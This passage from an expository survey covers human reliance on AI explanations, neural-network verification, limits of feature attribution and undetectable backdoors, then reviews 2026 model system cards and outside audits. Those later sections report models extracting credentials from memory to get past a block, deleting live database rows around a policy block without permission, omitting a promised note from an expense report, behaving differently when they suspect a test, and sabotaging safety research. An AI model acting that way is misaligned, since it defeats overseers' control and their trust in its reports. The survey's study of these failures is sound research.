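Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted a model's outputs, saw explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. In one version of the test, the explanations were for other examples. In the other, the students predicted the model's outputs for edited copies of inputs, and the explanations were for the originals. The models were wrong in half the cases, so students couldn't succeed by working out the right answer themselves.

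Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which scores the parts of an input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%. Showing the most similar typical example raised accuracy on edited inputs by almost 10 points from 63%. Even these two results are tentative, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and about one in 20 would pass their statistical threshold by chance.

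The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. A combination of several methods scored 5.1 out of 7 on the income data, one of the highest ratings, but improved the students' predictions there by only 0.3 percentage points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that a student who rated an explanation highly was more likely to predict correctly.

### People and models as teams

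In several early experiments, explanations seemed to help people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the models in these experiments were much more accurate than the participants, so people could improve just by agreeing with the model more often. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model scored 87% by itself.

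Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Highlighting the words behind the recommendation gave 88%, which was not significantly different.

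No type of explanation, even one written by a person, was significantly better than showing the model's confidence in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily see the model's mistakes there.

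*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments on people working with AI more broadly. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

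The same researchers' 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only small samples. The update also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. This correlation can't show that explanations improve judgement, because it would also appear if people simply deferred more to a stronger model.

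### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because they weigh the effort of checking it. Someone can accept the model's answer, redo the task, or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes as much work as redoing the task, the explanation saves no effort, and many people will accept the answer unchecked.

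A simplified calculation shows when checking a model's answer is worthwhile. Let b be the value of a correct decision, p the probability that the model is right, and c the cost of a check that always leads to the right decision. Accepting the answer is worth pb on average and checking it is worth b − c, so checking is worthwhile only if c < (1 − p)b. Using the explanation to check makes sense only if that also costs less than redoing the task. If a correct decision earns 50 cents and the model is right 80% of the time, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the model is right 98% of the time, a check is worth only one cent, so people have less reason to check as models improve.

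Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 participants. People had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, and when the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, which are hard to solve unaided. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, presumably because they were tedious to follow. Colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall eliminated overreliance, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The results mostly fit the argument, but the researchers had expected the highlighted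 path to help in medium mazes too.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because an unbroken path proves that the exit is right. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations are useful only insofar as they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. This would explain the beer review results, since a few highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive, and judging the whole review took only about 17 seconds anyway.

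### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models produce fluent explanations of their answers, often without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

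| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Without help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the team had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether its answer was right or wrong, while sources alone helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they sometimes contradicted the model. Sources that repeated the model's mistake wouldn't have helped people notice it.

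The effort of checking seems to matter here too. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Opening one was associated with spending 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open a source, which could explain the difference.

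People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. One self-contradictory explanation included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants would struggle to check. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer that was right half the time.

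| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their table doesn't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Arguments on both sides look best for catching errors, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so its standard error is around 5 points and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

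### Experiments with doctors

Experts may get more from an explanation because they know enough to find fault with it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4, a model from 2023. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

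However, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also had better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave this reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this restriction also removed many of the cases where help could have mattered, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

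Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning and 25–31% without it. These figures give little evidence for Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. Radiologists did much worse with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, adopting the first diagnosis 63–80% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

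Sources can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. After answering each question, they saw a language model's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

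Chanda and colleagues separately analyzed the cases where relying on the model could change the result. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model wrong, they kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. In this second group, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

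These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. No group saw the answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources and how much from having a second chance to think.

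Still, the result suggests that a check has to be able to expose errors as well as be easy to do. In the maze, following the path catches every mistake. A physician can quickly see that a passage is about the right disease, but the answer may still be wrong.

Relying on the citations was still reasonable, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the others. Fok and Weld distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. Trusting answers that seem well supported is a sensible strategy, but it fails when such an answer is wrong, which is the kind of error a human reviewer is there to catch.

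### Lay users, experts and auditors

None of these experiments gives lay people and experts the same task, so they can't show directly who benefits more. But Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem. Those who already knew the answer judged the AI's answer best when they saw no explanation, with 80% accuracy. Those who couldn't solve the problem scored 47% without an explanation and 59% with the full reasoning. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because experts can check an explanation more easily but also need it less. Explanations are probably most useful to people who can't easily solve a problem themselves but can follow a solution.

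Expertise only partly protects doctors from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions, but no explanations, from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning with 50 physicians, in which the median score was 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

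A loan officer may have a few minutes for each application, while an auditor can spend days on 50 refusals, query the model and test the stated reasons. A check that takes too long for the officer may be worthwhile for the auditor, because finding one systematic fault could affect thousands of decisions. But the auditor also has a harder question to answer, because knowing that a refusal was correct doesn't show whether the model relied on the applicant's district. None of the experiments in this chapter tested professional auditors, and the AI agents that stood in for them in AuditBench sometimes followed false leads from their tools.

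### Helpful explanations that cannot be faithful

The explanations in the maze experiments helped people without describing how any real model worked, like the punctuation highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. The researchers simulated the AI and generated its paths.

People's impressions of an explanation are no better as evidence. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants found the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They found the model's actual reasoning the least helpful.

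An explanation that is closer to the model's real computation can also make people's decisions worse. A concept bottleneck model first identifies named concepts, then predicts from them. An exploratory analysis in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) suggests that when the model gets a concept wrong, people may reject its prediction even if the prediction is right. Letting people correct the concepts seemed to reduce the problem. The effect was small, and the analysis probably had too few participants.

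These experiments also need questions with known answers. For mortgages, the answer is often missing, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

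## Mathematical proofs: what can be guaranteed, and what cannot

However many applications a tester runs through the bank's model, there are always more that nobody tried. Formal verification can cover all of them for some claims. It starts from a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set violates the condition. The set can be infinite, such as every income between $40,000 and $150,000 combined with every debt below $50,000. (Zero-knowledge proofs show only that someone ran a computation as declared, not that its results are acceptable.)

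A verification program, or verifier, produces a proof, finds a counterexample, or reaches its time limit without an answer. It is sound if it never "proves" a false claim, and complete if it would settle every claim given enough time.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

Consider the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x ranges from 0 to 2 and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The simplest way to bound its output is to pass the whole interval through each operation.

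1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that, so its true range is 0 to 1. The interval from −1 to 2 is sound, because the output never leaves it, but it is three times too wide. This is because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The lower limit, for example, combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x = 0, with ReLU(x − 1) = 1, which requires x = 2.

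These bounds are enough to prove that the output stays below 3, but not that it stays below 1.6, which is also true. Branching fixes this by splitting the inputs into pieces and bounding each piece separately.

| Pieces | Bounds on each piece | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1, 1 to 2 | 0 to 1, 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1, 1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 1, 0.5 to 1.5, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

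The last row proves the claim about 1.6. With n equal pieces between 1 and 2, the upper bound is 1 + 1/n, which approaches the true maximum but never reaches it.

Keeping formulas instead of numbers works better here. Between 1 and 2, both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1, and splitting the input interval once, at 1, gives the true output range. The leading verifiers combine these ideas by bounding each neuron with straight lines and branching on whether a neuron is on or off.

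Branching also makes verification computationally demanding. Every neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Good bounds settle most branches early, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) concludes that such approximations work well in practice despite some very loose results.

A more basic reason to expect hard cases comes from 3-SAT puzzles, which involve deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". For any such puzzle, one can build a network with a single hidden layer that produces a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

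### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks.

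| Network | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone is stable within a given range of states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets a safety rule for a range of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
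| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Checking each collision-avoidance claim once took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 claims with a limit of about two minutes per claim.

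The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every claim about VGG-16 but fewer than two-thirds of the claims about transformers with one two-thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had already reduced them to two or three layers. Language models with billions of parameters are far larger than any network in the competition.

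Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One such classifier labelled 83.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct when every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. With the limit raised to 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5%.

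If the bank used a small network with 20 numerical fields instead of a language model, verification might well be practical. It would be useful to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same, or that changing only the postcode never changes the decision. Both claims involve comparing the same network's outputs on two inputs. The competition's old specification language couldn't express such comparisons directly, but the version released in 2026 can.

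Neither claim would settle whether the model treats the district fairly, because the employer's address may reveal it too.

### Why "robust" has a formula and "honest" doesn't

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes robustness as the property that small changes to the input produce only small changes to the output. For a classifier, this becomes a precise statement about one input x and a tolerance ε:

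for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f gives x′ the same label as x

Everything in the statement is a number or a comparison between numbers, so a verifier can work on it. But the statement may not capture what people care about. For instance, brighter light can change every pixel of a photograph by more than ε while the photograph still shows the same thing.

Honesty has no comparable formula. Roughly, a model is honest if it doesn't assert what it believes to be false. To turn this into a condition on a network, someone would have to define which outputs are assertions, what they mean and which activations amount to a belief. The methods for reading beliefs from activations are uncertain, so they can't yet provide the last of these definitions.

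The sentence classifiers in the table come closest. Their benchmark, safeNLP, is partly about whether chatbots say they are machines when asked. A language model converts each question into 30 numbers, which define a point. The benchmark uses the smallest box that contains all the points from generated rewordings of a question. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier classifies every point in the box as the same kind of question.

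α,β-CROWN disproved 61% of these claims. Some of the counterexamples may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. A proof has the opposite problem, since a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. It also covers only the small classifier and not the chatbot, which could recognise the question and still lie.

The truth of the reason in a refusal letter can be stated only partly in formal terms. "If the letter cites debt, then lowering the debt to a stated level changes the decision" is nearly formal, but it still needs a test for whether a letter cites debt. A second network could perform that test, but then the proof would be only as good as that network.

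### Checking the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A verdict that no counterexample exists depends on the verifier, a complicated program that may have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times.

Such errors can also go unnoticed. For most claims the organisers don't know the right answer, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about vision transformers, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT finished tenth and had ten penalties on other benchmarks, so I am cautious about that result. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most of the claims with counterexamples in advance, so it is poor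 at exposing false proofs. To catch them, two other benchmarks contain puzzles with known answers or hidden counterexamples.

A proof may also fail to hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network rounds at every step. Near a decision boundary, rounding can change the answer, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the competition's rules can't remove this problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead treats the network as ordinary software and provides 912 pieces of code with known verdicts for testing verifiers.

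A verifier could also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Several research groups are working on this, and the competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. General-purpose proof assistants such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step, are harder to use for trained networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the software, because even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. A theorem about a particular network has to include its weights, so this obstacle remains even as AI gets better at writing computer-checked mathematics.

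Two researchers built the verifier Vibecheck in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. It came second in the competition, settling 3,108 claims with no penalties. This is good evidence that the tool works, but its verdicts still depend on whether code written by a language model is correct.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a mechanism

The proofs above treat a network as a list of operations and don't use any knowledge of what it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a model's mechanism makes a proof shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

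There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs, so the direct proof tries them all. The researchers then examined how the models worked. Each model had one attention head, which gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it and copied whatever it attended to. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. Knowing this, the researchers could check far fewer cases and prove that the rest were no worse.

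| Proof | Computing operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees almost as much. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation isn't exact. In a circuit test, researchers can set the unexplained parts to their average activity, but a proof has to allow for the worst values those parts could take.

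A proof's length therefore measures understanding only in combination with the strength of its guarantee. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short and requires no understanding. Among proofs that guarantee about the same accuracy, a shorter one generally reflects a better grasp of the mechanism. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to score explanations on accuracy and simplicity together, and cites later work that develops it.

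The approach also avoids part of the non-identifiability problem, in which several circuits fit the same behaviour, because the guarantee is valid whichever explanation the researchers start from. A bad explanation only makes the guarantee weak.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose a model's correct answer leads by a margin of 0.9, and ten parts that nobody understands (real networks have far more) each add or subtract 0.1. If the parts behave like independent coin tosses, they overturn the answer only when all ten subtract, which happens once in 1,024 cases. A proof that includes no information about how the parts combine has to allow for that case on every input, so it can't guarantee any accuracy.

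An accuracy guarantee is also weaker than a proof about every input. If a bank proved that its model follows the lending policy in 95% of applications, the other 5% could still all come from one district.

### Questions that input attributions can't settle

Mathematics can also show that a method cannot answer some questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves such a result for the input attribution methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output for a set of comparison inputs. Both are also linear. If a model just adds up separate contributions from each field, a field's score depends only on that field's contribution.

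Suppose the refused applicant earns $60,000 and wants to know whether earning a little more would help. We compare this applicant with one other, who earns $100,000. Here are two possible models that use only income.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $70,000 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| $100,000 | +2 | +2 |

Because both methods satisfy completeness, they give income an attribution of 0 − 2 = −2 in both models. Yet a raise of $10,000 would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. In terms of Pando's information bound, the attribution adds no information about which model she faces.

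The theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the applicant's value, and any test that uses only the attribution to decide between them. In the worst case, the test's rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms, which is also true of guessing. This requires two assumptions:

- Some of the comparison inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
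- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either response near the applicant and bend as needed elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, training ten networks on each. They tested whether explanation methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. They found the right answers by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images.

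The theorem has several limits. A gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change, and most attribution methods work for linear models. Extra knowledge about the model also helps. For example, a formal proof that more income never lowers the score would rule out model B. Most usefully, anyone who can query the model can run a counterfactual test instead. The theorem also doesn't imply that attributions always fail, so it is consistent with Pando's positive results for some of them.

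*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features that carry overlapping information, such as a postcode and an employer's address. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so a single ranking for all those models must be wrong about some of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer, in Lean. The theorem is about attribution in general, not any particular trained network. It matters to someone who wants one ranking for every model the bank might have trained, but not to the applicant, who is asking about the one model that refused her.

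### Faults that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. A dishonest company could deliver a model that passes every accuracy test but contains a hidden backdoor. Someone with the secret key could then reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly.

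They proved two results about how hard such a fault is to detect. First, for any model, no efficient tester who can only query it and lacks the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Second, for certain simple kinds of network, no efficient method can distinguish an altered model from an honestly trained one, even if the tester also has the weights and the training data.

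Both results assume that the dishonest company controls the training and that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve, as much of modern cryptography also assumes. The second result has been proved only for simple networks, so it doesn't establish that a fault could be hidden equally well in a modern language model. But it does rule out a general guarantee that an inspector with full access will find any hidden fault.

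The second result also limits formal verification. Suppose a training method always produced robust networks, and a dishonest trainer could make indistinguishable copies that were not robust. A sound verifier would never certify the copies, so if it efficiently certified the robust networks, anyone could use it to tell the two apart. The theorem rules this out. An efficient, sound verifier would therefore have to leave almost all the robust networks uncertified too.

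Even if the bank can't find a fault, it may be able to prevent or disable it. The bank could require proof that the company ran an agreed training procedure correctly, but the proof must also cover the random choices made during training. This is much harder if the bank is paying for the company's expertise and can't specify the procedure itself. Adding random noise to each application before the model processes it can also disable some faults, but the bank needs to know roughly how large the secret changes could be. Retraining the model briefly is less dependable, because some faults survive it.

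Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a common kind of attack can't achieve the same secrecy. In this attack, the model learns which inputs should trigger the fault solely from labelled examples in its training data. If ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it the same way. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, no fault was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

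However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the fault, and a bank with no reason to suspect a fault won't have them. Reconstructing the trigger of a known fault is also a different task from discovering that the model has a fault.

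## Audits of released models: what developers report and what regulators accept

Nobody can prove much about a leading language model, so companies rely on many partial tests to decide whether to release one. They publish some of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, faults and safeguards. Three of Anthropic's assessments from 2026 show how much weight the company gives in practice to evidence from a model's internals.

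### A 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

By February 2026 Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than its predecessors. Staff could normally use a new version as soon as it passed the tests run during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that this time a small group first examined the model for 24 hours, while the company kept it away from tools that could act on internal systems.

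The group ran about a dozen checks, mostly of behaviour. An auditing model put the new model through simulated situations, security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights, and software replayed a week of real coding requests. In one check that also used the model's internals, the group repeated the simulated audit while weakening activations linked to being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test should then behave worse. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February.

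The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for real work under monitoring. In one session, an early version lacked the credentials to sign a code change, so it tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents of reckless behaviour, nearly all in early versions. It says the review missed this behaviour because very long working sessions are hard to imitate in simulated audits, rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find, and a one-day deadline made the group focus on blatant failures.

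Researchers later used an activation verbaliser, a language model that describes activations in words, to estimate how often the model suspected a test without saying so. The estimate depends heavily on whether they count turns, conversations or complete investigations, which can each contain several conversations. In the simulated audits, about 8% of the model's turns showed some awareness of a test, mostly unspoken. Unspoken awareness appeared in about 29% of conversations and in most investigations. In real coding sessions, it appeared in only seven of about 2,700 turns. A probe for the same property was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

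Anthropic considered 29% low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour in unusual situations. The percentage alone doesn't support that, because its importance depends on how much suspicion affects behaviour. The experiment with weakened activations is better evidence. Weakening them made an early version somewhat more willing to help with misuse but hardly changed how much it deceived people, and random directions had smaller effects. Even with the intervention, the model misbehaved less than its predecessors did without one. Stronger interventions would have garbled the output, so some of the suspicion may have remained.

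Another experiment varied the strength of a sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", which was active in the session with the missing credentials. Weakening the feature made the model try ordinary solutions instead of searching for credentials. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model more often stopped and refused. An auditor who saw only that the feature was active therefore couldn't have told whether it was encouraging the search or holding it back.

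The researchers compared the model before and after post-training to find out where such behaviour came from. They struggled to attribute the changes to particular internal mechanisms. In some cases, simply searching the training data for key phrases and commands turned up examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners for cyber defence instead of releasing it to the public, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Evidence from the model's internals supported the assessment of its character, but Anthropic based the release decision on tests of its capabilities.

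### Claude Opus 5 and the readings of its activations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes how a Claude model investigated transcripts that behavioural monitors had flagged. It used a natural-language autoencoder to look for thoughts missing from the written reasoning. Another step grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

In one transcript, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules covered the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. The autoencoder's descriptions of the same passage included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. In another transcript, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model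 used a workaround without asking. The descriptions suggested that it represented the user as having approved, although the user had not.

Anyone could have found the missing note or the forbidden deletion by reading the transcripts. The autoencoder added a possible motive, but none of the published examples tests that motive by changing the activations. The lack of a test matters because Karvonen and colleagues found that such descriptions didn't help an investigator predict what caused a model's behaviour. Anthropic also cautions that the activations came from an earlier version of the model than the one it released. Since the investigator mostly read suspicious transcripts, we can't tell from its findings how common these motives are.

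Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by Opus 5 as very low, mainly because the model was no more capable overall than one already on the market, it did well in behavioural tests, and monitoring of training and internal use had found nothing worse than before. Readings of the model's internals appear in a separate discussion of whether those tests are reliable. Worrying internal evidence doesn't necessarily stop a release. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of transgressing. The company still released the model, with a more restricted version, Fable 5, for general use.

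In August, Anthropic's periodic risk report changed the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains that disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the new rating. So the change was based on what models had done rather than on a new finding about their internals.

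### What outside reviewers could see

Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute a pre-release version of Opus 5 and published the institute's findings word for word. The institute could read the model's full chain of thought, but its statement doesn't mention access to activations. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. When started partway through an act of sabotage, Opus 5 actively continued it in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5.

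That is a large improvement, but the institute doubts how well the result predicts behaviour in real use. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time when asked to tell real usage data from synthetic copies. The model rarely mentioned being tested, but it might recognise a test and act on that without writing it down. The institute also tested only for sabotage of research, in a limited number of scenarios.

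METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed Opus 5.5 under narrower terms. It had access through the standard API for ten business days and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR was unpaid and signed off on the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft. METR stated that it did not assess the model's alignment. Even a genuine outside review can therefore leave the developer's claims about the model's internals unchecked.

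Other critics had only the published cards to work from. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the card for Mythos 5.2, where 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of a test, compared with 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the awareness affected a concrete choice, so these figures aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how behaviour changed. The audit makes the model look too safe if the model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, but could make it look too dangerous if it plays along with an obviously fake scenario.

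*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's openness about its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the step from data to risk category "a function of vibes". He still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low.

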